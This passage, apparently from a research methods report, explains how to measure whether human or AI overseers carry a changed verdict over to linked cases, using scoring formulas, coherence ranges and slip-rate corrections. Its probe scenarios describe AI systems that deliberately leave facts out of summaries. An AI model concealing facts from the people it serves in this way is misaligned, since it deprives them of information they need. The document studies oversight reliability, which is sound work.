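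It isn't known why the order of cases matters, and a changed verdict on the second of two cases is weak evidence that anyone reasoned from the first. If the missing-page case comes just before the hall case in the probe items, the overseer may judge the hall case more harshly by contrast, because its system knew about the lease. If the hall case follows another obvious concealment, she may condemn it because the two seem alike. Either effect could be mistaken for propagation from the discussion.

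The experimenter should give each overseer the items in a different random order, keep near misses away from the linked items they resemble, and put unrelated cases in between. Reversing the order for half the overseers isn't enough because, as Troop and Lagnado point out, it mixes cases judged alone with cases judged after another. It is better if each item comes first for some overseers, so that the experimenter can compare verdicts on it with and without earlier probe items. If the overseer is a model, the experimenter can save the conversation after the discussion and ask about each item in a separate copy.

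The order of questions about a single item also matters. Leloup and colleagues found that asking about an act's wrongness affected later judgments of how much punishment it deserved, but not the reverse. The experimenter should therefore ask for the verdict before asking about seriousness or punishment.

### A timetable for one overseer

The schedule below uses parallel sets and spreads the test over three weeks.

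| Day | What the overseer does | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judges the school-board summary among the items of one parallel set | She gives no reasons, and nobody tells her which case will come up again |
| 8 | Judges the school-board summary again, hears the arguments and gives a new verdict | The repeat before the arguments catches a verdict that switches without them |
| 8, straight after | States what changed her mind | Half the overseers do this after the probe items instead |
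| 9 | Judges the other parallel set, one item at a time, without going back | The experimenter has checked the transcript overnight and replaced leaked items |
| 9, after the last item | Answers questions about the facts, relevant differences and exceptions, and says whether she still holds the principle and the new school-board verdict | These questions would give away the links if they came earlier |
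| 23 | Judges the school-board summary, half the old probe items and as many new ones | The new items have the same kinds of link and the same distances |

If an overseer gives an unforeseen reason on day 8, the experimenter postpones the probe items while raters judge the new links. For overseers who give their reason last, the experimenter uses a set of probe items that covers several likely reasons and sorts the items afterwards.

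On day 23, the old items show whether her verdicts have lasted, but she may just remember her earlier answers, or the earlier questions may have made her more coherent. The new items show whether she can still apply the principle to a case she hasn't seen. The control group follows the same timetable but discusses an unrelated case, so the experimenter can see how much the questions alone increase coherence.

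## Scoring full and partial propagation

Once the overseer has judged the last item, the experimenter has one list of verdicts from before the discussion and one from after it, and must work out how far the change carried over. The easiest way is to count. In the set of items described above, twelve have an entailed answer, counting the three contrapositive ones. On the other twelve, the near misses and unrelated items, the overseer's answer should stay the same. A first score is therefore

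(share of linked items that moved to the entailed verdict) − (share of other items that moved)

An overseer who moves on nine of the linked items and three of the others scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

The experimenter should leave out linked items on which she already gave the entailed verdict, because she could not change her verdict to one she already held. If she condemned four of the twelve before the discussion and condemns all twelve afterwards, she changed her verdict on eight out of eight. With parallel sets, the experimenter has to use her earlier verdict on an item's twin to decide whether to leave the item out.

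The trouble with this score is that very different overseers can get the same one:

| Linked items that moved | Other items that moved | Score | What the overseer seems to be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | Applying the principle everywhere, including where it doesn't apply |
| 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.50 | Missing some cases and overreaching on others |
| 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.50 | Applying the principle to half the cases and never overreaching |

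The experimenter would do better to publish the two shares side by side, as Huang and colleagues did with the positive and negative ripple rates of edited models. The experimenter should also report near misses separately from unrelated items, and near links separately from far ones, because an overseer who changes the verdict on six linked items may have changed it on all the near ones and none of the far ones.

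### Weights, and a code for retraction

The experimenter can account for link strength by giving each strong link a weight of 1 and each weak link a weight of 0.5, then dividing the weight of the links on which the overseer's verdict changed by the total weight. Suppose eight of the twelve links are strong and four are weak. An overseer who changes their verdict on seven strong links and two weak ones scores (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.80. One who changes their verdict on five strong links and all four weak ones scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.70, although both changed nine verdicts. The 0.5 weight is arbitrary, so the experimenter should choose it before seeing any verdicts. On the strong links alone, the two overseers score 7/8 and 5/8.

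Weights don't help with the items that stayed put. An overseer may have kept her old verdict because she gave up the principle, because she disputes a fact, or because she failed to notice that her answers conflict. Her answers to the questions after the last item allow the experimenter to code each linked item:

| Code | What the overseer does | Propagation? | Incoherence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | Accepts the premises and gives the entailed verdict | Yes | No |
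| Retracted | Keeps her old verdict on the item and gives up or narrows the principle, perhaps along with the new school-board verdict | No | No |
| Not bound | Rejects a factual premise, or names a difference that matters | Leave out | Leave out |
| Unresolved | Accepts every premise and keeps her old verdict on the item | No | Yes |

Suppose two overseers each change their verdicts on nine of the twelve linked items. The first has narrowed her principle to exempt the other three, while the second still holds it without exceptions. Both have a propagation rate of 75%, but the first has no unresolved items and the second has three. Giving half a point for a retraction would be a mistake, because a retraction like the first overseer's restores coherence completely but doesn't extend her new verdict to the exempted items. Recording both facts requires two numbers, the propagation rate and the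 count of unresolved items.

### How far a probability should move

Yes-or-no verdicts also miss changes of degree. An overseer who goes from "certainly acceptable" to "probably acceptable" has partly changed her view, but a count of changed verdicts leaves this out. If she gives probabilities instead, the experimenter can calculate how much each probability should have changed.

Suppose the discussion was about claim A, that a certain system deliberately leaves out facts that would cause delay. The probe item is claim C, that the summary this system wrote for the charity's trustees lacks something they needed to know. Nobody has discussed that summary. The McGuire-Wyer equation, which came up earlier in connection with the Socratic effect, connects the two claims:

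P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not-A) × P(C given not-A)

Wyer and Albarracin explain where the equation comes from. McGuire observed that people can connect two beliefs in an argument of the form "A; if A, then C; therefore C". Wyer added that C might be true for other reasons, and a second argument, "not A; if not A, then C; therefore C", covers that possibility. Each half of the equation corresponds to one of these arguments. The equation closely fit people's answers for invented facts about genes, events in stories and events that might really happen.

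Before the discussion, the overseer gives A a probability of 0.2. She thinks that C has a probability of 0.9 if A is true, and 0.3 if it isn't, since even an honest system makes mistakes. After the discussion, she gives A a probability of 0.8. Her probability for C should then go from

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The required rise in her probability for C is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.36, which is the change in her probability for A times the difference between the two conditional probabilities. This holds as long as those conditional probabilities stay the same. If her probability for C in fact rises from 0.42 to 0.60, a change of 0.18, half of the required change has carried over.

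This ratio is unreliable when the required change is small. If the conditionals were 0.60 and 0.55, C should rise by only 0.03, and an overseer who rounds to the nearest tenth could score 0% or 333%. The experimenter should therefore set a minimum required change, such as 0.2, and drop items below it. Averaging can also hide overshooting, because an overseer who scores 150% and another who scores 50% average 100%, which looks like perfect propagation.

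The ratio is also reliable only if the overseer's initial answers fitted the equation. If she had given C a probability of 0.60 before the discussion instead of 0.42, a rise of 0.18 would have brought her to the value the equation requires, yet the ratio would still be 50%. The experimenter should report how far her final answer is from that value as well as how far it moved.

### When the conditionals change too

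A discussion of A may also change what the overseer thinks would follow from A. Suppose a debater mentions that the system nearly always includes legal restrictions, whatever else it leaves out. The main problem with the charity's hall was its lease, so the overseer now gives C a probability of 0.7 if A is true and 0.2 if it isn't. Her probability for C should then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which is what she said. Her answer is therefore coherent with her new conditionals, although it moved only half as far as the original ones required.

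One can separate the two influences by multiplying each change by the average, before and after, of whatever it acts on:

- The rise in A contributed 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, because the difference between the conditionals averaged 0.55.
- The fall in P(C given A) contributed −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10, because P(A) averaged 0.5.
- The fall in P(C given not-A) contributed −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, because P(not-A) averaged 0.5.

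These add up to the observed rise of 0.18. The discussion pushed C up through A and partly down again by another route.

If the arguments bore on C only through A, the conditionals should have stayed where they were, and lowering them may be a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, much like narrowing a principle after seeing a hard case. The numbers alone can't distinguish this from learning something about the lease. The experimenter should ask for the conditionals both before the discussion and after it, check whether anything in the transcript would explain the difference, and calculate the required change both ways. (Asking has the drawback already described, that people who state every part of an argument tend to make the parts fit.)

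### Ranges instead of exact answers

An experimenter may not know P(C given not-A), perhaps because the question seemed too odd to ask, but the overseer's other answers still limit what she can say about C. Evans and colleagues use two such limits.

The weaker limit comes from probabilistic validity, Adams's rule that the conclusion's uncertainty (1 minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the overseer gives "if A, then C" a probability of 0.8 and A a probability of 0.9, the uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.1. C's uncertainty can then be at most 0.3, so its probability must be at least 0.7. If she instead gives the premises probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, their uncertainties add up to 1.7 and any answer about C will pass. The test is therefore useful only for premises she believes quite firmly.

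Coherence is a stricter test. It requires all her probabilities to obey the probability axioms, and Evans and colleagues apply it on the assumption that the probability of "if A, then C" is P(C given A). With the same premises, the probability that A and C are both true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A is false with probability 0.1, and C could be true in all or none of those cases, so the probability of C must be between 0.72 and 0.82. An answer of 0.7 passes the first test but is too low to be coherent.

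Coherence also limits the conclusions of fallacies, although nothing follows from their premises for certain. With the conditional at 0.8 and the second premise at 0.9, the ranges are:

| Inference | Second premise | Conclusion | Coherent range for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | A | C | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Modus tollens | not C | not A | 0.88 to 1 |
| Denying the antecedent | not A | not C | 0.02 to 0.92 |
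| Affirming the consequent | C | A | 0 to 0.50 |

When the experimenter does know P(C given not-A), the range for modus ponens shrinks to the single value in the McGuire-Wyer equation.

### Students' answers to separate and grouped statements

Evans and colleagues measured how often people's answers fall within these ranges. They gave 46 students at the University of Saskatchewan 48 conditionals about Canada in the next ten years, for example that skin cancer would become rarer if more people used sunscreen. Half the students rated the probability of the conditionals in one list and of the separate events and their negations in another. The other half saw each complete argument, with "given" above the premises and "therefore" above the conclusion, and rated the probability of each line.

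The students who saw separate statements gave a coherent probability for the conclusion 51% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw whole arguments. The rates for probabilistic validity were 82% and 87%, counting only the 24 conditionals that people found more believable.

These hit rates overstate the students' coherence because some of the ranges are wide. A person who picked probabilities at random would land in a range from 0.4 to 1 six times out of ten, and would be coherent 90% of the time on the table's item about denying the antecedent. Evans and colleagues therefore subtracted the width of the range from each hit. After this correction, the students' coherence was only 0.02 above chance with separate statements and 0.09 above chance with whole arguments. An experimenter who scores overseers by ranges should make the same correction.

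The results also varied by inference. With whole arguments, students did better than chance on modus ponens and on both fallacies. On modus tollens, both groups were coherent less often than random answers would have been. Evans and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they did find that students underrated negations. Positive statements received an average probability of 0.52 and negative ones 0.39, so a statement and its negation added up to about 0.91 instead of 1. This is possibly because a negation covers several possibilities without naming them. "Class sizes are not reduced" includes classes that grow and classes that stay the same, and people may give it a lower probability than the total they would give those two cases separately.

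This matters for the playground item, which depends on modus tollens. An overseer who does badly on it may have failed to extend her principle, or she may just have trouble with negations, as most people do. To avoid the "not", the experimenter can ask how probable it is that the author *included* every fact that would have changed the committee's decision. The experimenter can also ask her for the probabilities of a few unrelated statements and their negations, to check whether each pair adds up to 1.

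The scoring may explain part of the apparent conflict between the modest hit rates and the close fit that Wyer found. If the coherent range is 0.72 to 0.82, answers of 0.71 and 0.10 both count as misses. An error of 0.05 is small by Wyer's measure but can turn a hit into a miss. For partial propagation, the distance from the range is more informative than whether the answer falls inside it.

### Measures for models without an answer key

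Scores of this kind for AI models grew out of the difficulty of checking a model's answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, pointed out that one can still detect a mistake if the model's answers to related questions can't all be right. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events, gave each inconsistency a violation score between 0 and 1, and called those scoring above 0.2 strong.

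| Check | Violation score | Strong violations by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance of P(A) + P(not-A) from 1 | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest difference between rewordings of a question | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity, such as a world record that can only improve | (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% |

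Because the Bayes' rule score takes a square root, a difference of 0.04 is enough for a score of 0.2, while on negation the probabilities have to be off by the full 0.2. The scores therefore aren't enough to conclude that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

The same researchers also tested an a fortiori link, similar to the one between the leaking roof and the cracked beam. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. The same is true of an overseer who condemns the roof omission but excuses the beam omission.

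Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) criticised these scores in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* for being hard to combine and for treating different kinds of error the same way. A forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 is off by 0.1, and so is one who gives them 0.89 and 0.01. But the second forecaster has put the chance that the claim is false at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other.

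Their alternative treats the probabilities as prices for bets and measures the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. The trader deals with a market maker whose prices adjust to each bet, so the profit is finite. If p is the probability of a claim and q that of its negation, the profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

For 0.5 and 0.6 this comes to 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as their threshold for a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01 it comes to 0.057. They also offer a statistical measure, which divides the error by the spread expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling. One of their ten checks, ExpEvidence, is the same as the McGuire-Wyer equation, so an experimenter can apply their statistical formula directly to an overseer's answers.

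Later research shows that the choice of measure can change which model looks more consistent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, which stated its probabilities in its replies. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Over 480 such pairs, Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average and Qwen's by 0.122, but Jev's were off by more than 0.1 in 19.0% of pairs and Qwen's in only 11.9%. The two measures give different rankings because Jev made more errors of moderate size, while Qwen made fewer but larger ones.

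Li and colleagues also counted pairs in which a model gave a statement and its negation probabilities on the same side of 0.5, and so would accept both or reject both. When they instead read Qwen's probabilities from the first word of its answer, Qwen rejected both in 196 pairs. They warn that a model whose answers lie near 0 or 1 can look coherent merely because it is confident, since such answers leave little room for error. An overseer who leaves a discussion more confident could therefore do better on a linear score without having become more coherent.

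Different checks can also give different results for the same model. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five language models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in at most 10% of cases, but reversed the expected order between smaller and larger doses in about 30%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) scores implication, transitivity, negation and mutual exclusivity separately, and an experimenter should do the same for modus ponens, contrapositive and a fortiori items.

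Another test uses negation. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes simulated people who see a claim, their own earlier probability and their peers' reports. The test negates the claim and converts every number to match, so the new answer should be one minus the original. One could test an overseer model the same way, by negating a probe item and restating everything the model has read about it to match.

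The score most similar to McGuire-Wyer's is in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which applies the same equation to seven current models. In separate calls, each model estimated, for example, how likely a textile plant was to close, how likely it was that a newspaper that had reported on the plant was careful, and how likely the closure was if the newspaper was careful and if it was not. Potash measured the gap between the direct estimate of closure and the one calculated from the other answers in log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, which is less than two percentage points, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap of 0.37.

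These questions had correct answers, and in every model larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash had usually misjudged the closure, while Haiku had more often misjudged the parts. So when an overseer's probability for C is lower than the equation implies, the mistake may be in the conditionals she stated rather than in her answer about C.

Judge models, whose work is closest to an overseer's, are more inconsistent. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six of them 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The researchers coded "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. Because breaking any rule breaks the whole set, they called a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the set differed from its highest verdict on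 any single rule.

The verdicts almost always agreed with one another when a judge gave them all in one response, but roughly 40% to 80% of conversations produced a contradiction when it judged each rule in a separate call. The Canadian students were likewise more coherent when they saw the whole argument.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the way the score combines verdicts. If a judge wrongly reported a violation just 1% of the time, independently for each rule, 57 separate verdicts would include at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. But when Liao and colleagues compared the rules one by one, each judge's verdicts still shifted significantly on most of them, nearly always towards leniency when the other rules were present. An experimenter with many probe items should also score each one separately, because an overseer can easily fail if it has to get every item right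 to pass.

### Three overseers with the same final answer

Ruth, Omar and Lena each start with a probability of 0.2 for A and conditionals of 0.9 and 0.3, and each end with 0.8 for A and 0.60 for C. Ruth starts with 0.42 for C and keeps her conditionals. Omar also starts with 0.42 for C but lowers his conditionals to 0.7 and 0.2. Lena keeps both her conditionals and her probability of 0.60 for C throughout.

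| Score | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on C crossed 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Left out, already above 0.5 |
| Share of the required rise, original conditionals | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of the required rise, final conditionals | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Final distance from the equation | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Lowest probabilistically valid answer | 0.70, so she fails | 0.50, so he passes | 0.70, so she fails |
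| Coherent range | 0.72 to 0.92, so she fails | 0.56 to 0.76, so he passes | 0.72 to 0.92, so she fails |
| Statistical measure (violation above 0.129) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |

Ruth gets full marks when verdicts are counted, although half of the required change is missing. She also would not be flagged for a strong violation at a threshold of 0.2, but she fails the statistical measure by a wide margin. Omar passes every test of coherence, and only a comparison with his earlier conditionals shows that he did something other than extend his new belief.

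Every measure of final coherence gives Ruth and Lena the same result. These measures were designed for models that answer once, and they can't distinguish an overseer who moved halfway from one who never moved. An overseer with no opinions can even score well on them. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence. To measure propagation, the experimenter needs an overseer whose belief in A has changed, her probabilities for C before and after the change, and both sets of conditionals.

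## Separating failed propagation from ordinary inconsistency

An overseer who gives the entailed verdict on seven of ten linked cases may have failed to extend her new verdict to the other three. Or she may have extended it to all ten but answered three inconsistently, since people often answer the same question differently on different days. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs to know her reversal rate, which is the share of her verdicts that flip when she judges the same cases again with no new argument.

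### How often people reverse a moral judgment

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names in between so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

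The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. Of the ratings, 49% shifted, by about two points on average, and 14% reversed, meaning they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8% on the most stable dilemma to 20% on the least stable. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, which was labelled "neither". If those raters had been forced to pick a side and had done so at random, about half would have reversed too. The reversal rate for a plain choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" could therefore be nearer 20%.

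A week later, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time and answered questions about why they might have changed their minds. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they made only 19% of the reversals, barely more than their share of the sample. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would reverse. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had 4.9 times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the changes were probably not made for reasons, because changes made for reasons should last. They add that people often don't know why they changed their minds, so the self-reports are weak evidence.

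Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to general moral questionnaires were about as unstable as answers to dilemmas. Rehren had expected the dilemma answers to be less stable, since dilemmas are meant to be difficult. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had 122 adults judge dilemmas in two sessions. They averaged each person's five yes-or-no answers in each session and found a correlation of 0.66 between the averages. Slips partly cancel out in an average, so the single answers were probably less stable than this figure suggests.

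People waver more on cases that divide opinion. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs over as many as ten sessions. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, but 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in less than 2% of trials, so pressing the wrong button probably explains little of the inconsistency.

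Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which 404 people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also estimated, separately for each session, how much weight each person gave to features such as the patient's life expectancy. Some people's answers varied while their weights stayed much the same, and for others both changed. The first pattern looks like noise, but the second could be either noise or a real change of view.

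Researchers seldom measure how consistently people label the same texts when they repeat the task. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, a 2021 paper, reported no known earlier work on hate speech that had checked whether annotators agreed with themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's self-agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 on the labels, which the expert had devised. One person's results can't establish a typical figure, but the gap suggests that a reversal rate measured on one kind of question may not apply to another.

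Practice can also change people's answers. The annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) labelled the same texts before and after their main work, and a changed label may reflect a slip or something they learned. An overseer who judges dozens of probe items may likewise change a verdict by mistake or because of something they learned along the way.

### From reversals to slips

Suppose the overseer has a settled verdict on each item, but each time she answers there is a probability e that she gives the opposite one. Call this a slip, whether it comes from misreading, mood or anything else. Her answers on two occasions differ if exactly one of them is a slip, so

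reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

A reversal rate of 14% gives an error rate of e ≈ 0.076 per verdict. An overseer who has extended her new verdict to all ten probe items therefore has only a (1 − 0.076)¹⁰ ≈ 0.45 chance of giving the entailed verdict on all ten. If the experimenter required a perfect score, more than half of such overseers would fail.

The data from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow a rough check of this assumption. If everyone had a 14% chance of reversing on every dilemma, 40% of people would reverse none of their six judgments, 40% would reverse one, 16% two and 4% three or more. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and 5%. This is fairly close, but more people than predicted reversed either none or at least three, which suggests that some people are steadier than others.

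The third session offers another check. If someone's first two answers differ, one of them was a slip, and it is as likely to have been the second as the first. The chance of another reversal is therefore 50%. If the first two answers agree, the chance is only 8%. Pure slips would thus multiply the odds of a reversal by about 11 after an earlier one, whereas lasting changes of mind would not raise the odds at all. The observed figure of 4.9 lies in between, so the reversals may have been a mixture of slips and real changes. (The comparison is rough, because the 4.9 allows for differences between people and dilemmas.)

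With e known, the experimenter can correct a propagation score. Let s be the share of linked items to which the overseer has really extended her new verdict. She gives the entailed verdict on those items unless she slips, and on the others only if she slips. If she gives it on k of n items, then on average

k/n = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

and therefore

s = (k/n − e) / (1 − 2e)

For seven out of ten, this is (0.70 − 0.076) / 0.848 ≈ 0.74. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) / 0.848 ≈ 0.17, which gives a rough 95% interval from 0.40 to just over 1. The overseer may have extended her verdict to fewer than half the cases or to all of them.

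That standard error treats the ten items as a sample of all the cases her new verdict bears on. If the experimenter only wants to know about these ten, slips are the only source of error and the standard error falls to about 0.10. The formula can give impossible values, such as 1.09 for a perfect score. The experimenter should leave them as they are when averaging over overseers, because capping them at 1 would make the average too low.

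### Where the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that, before the discussion, the overseer's settled verdict on every linked item was the opposite of the entailed one. A single earlier answer doesn't establish this, because it may have been a slip. Suppose her settled verdict was already to condemn half of a large set of linked summaries, and the experimenter keeps only those she approved of when first asked. Even if the discussion has no effect, she will condemn 14% of the summaries kept when asked again, and the formula will give 8% propagation.

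Slips on the discussed case distort the results more. Suppose 100 overseers approve of the school-board summary and the discussion changes the minds of 20. About 18 of those 20 will then condemn the summary, but so will about six of the other 80, by mistake. A quarter of the apparent converts have therefore not changed their minds, and their unchanged verdicts on the probe items will look like failed propagation. If the experimenter asks about the summary again the next day and keeps only the overseers who condemn it both times, the share of false converts falls to about 3%, provided the slips on the two days are independent.

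An overseer's slips may not be independent. She may slip on many items in one sitting because she is tired or distracted, and one misreading of "knowingly" can cause errors on every item that depends on it. Suppose she answers at random one day in ten and slips on only 2.9% of items otherwise. Her average slip rate is still 0.076. If she is fully coherent, her chance of a perfect score is 67%, compared with 45% if slips were independent, and her chance of getting seven or fewer right is nearly 10%, compared with 3.5%. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of failed propagation than the formula implies. A correlation of just 0.1 between her results on different items raises the standard error for ten items from 0.17 to about 0.24.

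The expert in Shvets's study made correlated changes of this kind. In two of the three myths, the expert often assigned much the same functions on a later reading but started each one a step earlier or later, so neighbouring labels changed together.

Nor are slips equally likely on every item, as the kidney studies found. Suppose an overseer gives the entailed verdict on 95% of near items, where her slip rate is 0.01, and on 80% of far ones, where it is 0.13. Correcting both with the average rate of 0.07 makes it look as if the change carried over much less well to the far items:

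| Items | Entailed verdicts | Corrected with the average slip rate | Corrected with each group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Far | 80% | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Most of the apparent gap exists because the far items are harder. The discussion may also change the slip rate. For example, it may leave the overseer less sure of cases she used to find easy, and an estimate from before the discussion would then be too low.

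Some errors are systematic. An overseer who underrates negations will tend to make the same mistake every time she sees a contrapositive item, so her reversal rate won't reveal it.

### Repeats, controls and larger samples

The best way to separate failed propagation from ordinary inconsistency is to repeat some items in the same session. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, used repeats to study choices between risky options. They assumed that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of questions but may change between blocks, so they treated any reversal within a block as random error.

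Suppose 200 overseers judge the hall summary twice after the discussion, with different names and a dozen other items in between. Of these, 120 condemn it both times, 52 approve both times and 28 give one answer of each kind. The 28 are 14% of the total, so e is again 0.076. The share who condemn it twice should be

s(1 − e)² + (1 − s)e²

Setting this equal to 0.60 gives s ≈ 0.70, the share of overseers who really condemn the hall summary. About half of the 28 should have condemned it the first time and approved it the second. A very uneven split would suggest that the first question affected the answer to the second.

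This calculation still assumes that people who really condemn the summary err as often as those who really approve. With more repeats, the experimenter can drop that assumption too. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each problem four times and allowed two error rates per problem.

The experimenter can also reduce the noise by repeating items. If the overseer judges each item three times and the experimenter takes the majority verdict, a slip rate of 0.076 falls to 0.016, and a coherent overseer's chance of a perfect score on ten items rises from 45% to 85%. The experimenter should change names and details each time so that the overseer doesn't repeat a remembered answer.

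Untreated controls can improve the correction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants can serve as a rough example, since nobody tried to persuade them between sessions. If c is the share of linked items on which the controls give the entailed verdict, the experimenter can put it in place of e as the starting level:

s = (k/n − c) / (1 − c − e)

With c = 0.14, an average score of 70% gives 0.71 instead of 0.74. The controls' rate includes slips in the earlier verdicts and any effect of the repeated questions, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate those separately.

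More items also help, but slowly. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so reducing it from 0.17 to 0.05 would take nearly 120. A more modest aim is to tell a fully coherent overseer from one who extends her new verdict to about 70% of linked cases. If both slip at a rate of 0.076, they pass as follows:

| Test | Coherent overseer passes | Overseer who extends to 70% passes |
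|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 97% | 31% |
| At least 25 of 30 | 98% | 4% |

Ten items per overseer are too few to separate failed propagation from ordinary inconsistency, but 30 would be enough if the slips were independent. The items should also cover several links, with several cases for each. If all 30 depend on one disputed reading of a principle, they provide much less evidence than 30 separate tests.

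A multilevel regression can combine data from many overseers and items. In this model, the log-odds of an "unacceptable" verdict depend on the overseer's general strictness, the item's tendency to attract that verdict, and whether the discussion has taken place. Propagation is the extra change on linked items compared with near misses. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used models with separate terms for each person and each dilemma, which prevents the effects of a few erratic people or difficult cases from being mistaken for a general effect.

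Such a model also pulls uncertain individual scores towards the group's average. Suppose overseers' true propagation averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best estimate for the overseer who scored 0.74 with a standard error of 0.17 is about 0.64, because a high score from only ten items is probably partly luck. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) offers methods for estimating one person's true preferences from limited data. But if an overseer has judged ten items once each, no method can separate her slips from her views, and the experimenter should report only the group result.

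Estimates for a group are much more precise. With 100 overseers who judge ten items each, the standard error of the average in this example is about 0.03. But the average doesn't show how propagation is distributed across overseers. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone extended the verdict to half the cases or that half the overseers extended it to all of them. And if everyone judges the same ten items, the peculiarities of those items affect the average no matter how many overseers are added.

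### When the overseer is a model

A model can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations without remembering its earlier answers, so the experimenter can measure the slip rate on each item directly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on that question. This figure corresponds to e, not to the reversal rate, so it should be compared with the 0.076 estimated for people. It is higher, but the pairs were deliberately close in quality.

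The average conceals large differences between questions. The models never changed their answer on about 30% of questions, but on another 28% they gave an answer other than their majority one more than 20% of the time. A single slip rate would therefore be wrong for nearly every question. The experimenter needed 11 runs on average, and 15 for the most variable questions, to match the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time.

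Newer models can be inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on one benchmark, yet it gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In the other 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs chosen at random would disagree in at least 25.8% of all cases.

Averaging is an easy way to reduce this kind of noise. When *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested its judge model ten times on 200 items per task, the 95% intervals for average scores were at most 0.021 wide. But a narrow interval only means that the model would probably give a similar average if asked the same questions in the same way. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that a small judge that repeated its exact score 97.3% of the time agreed less well with human ratings than another small judge that did so 92.3%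 of the time.

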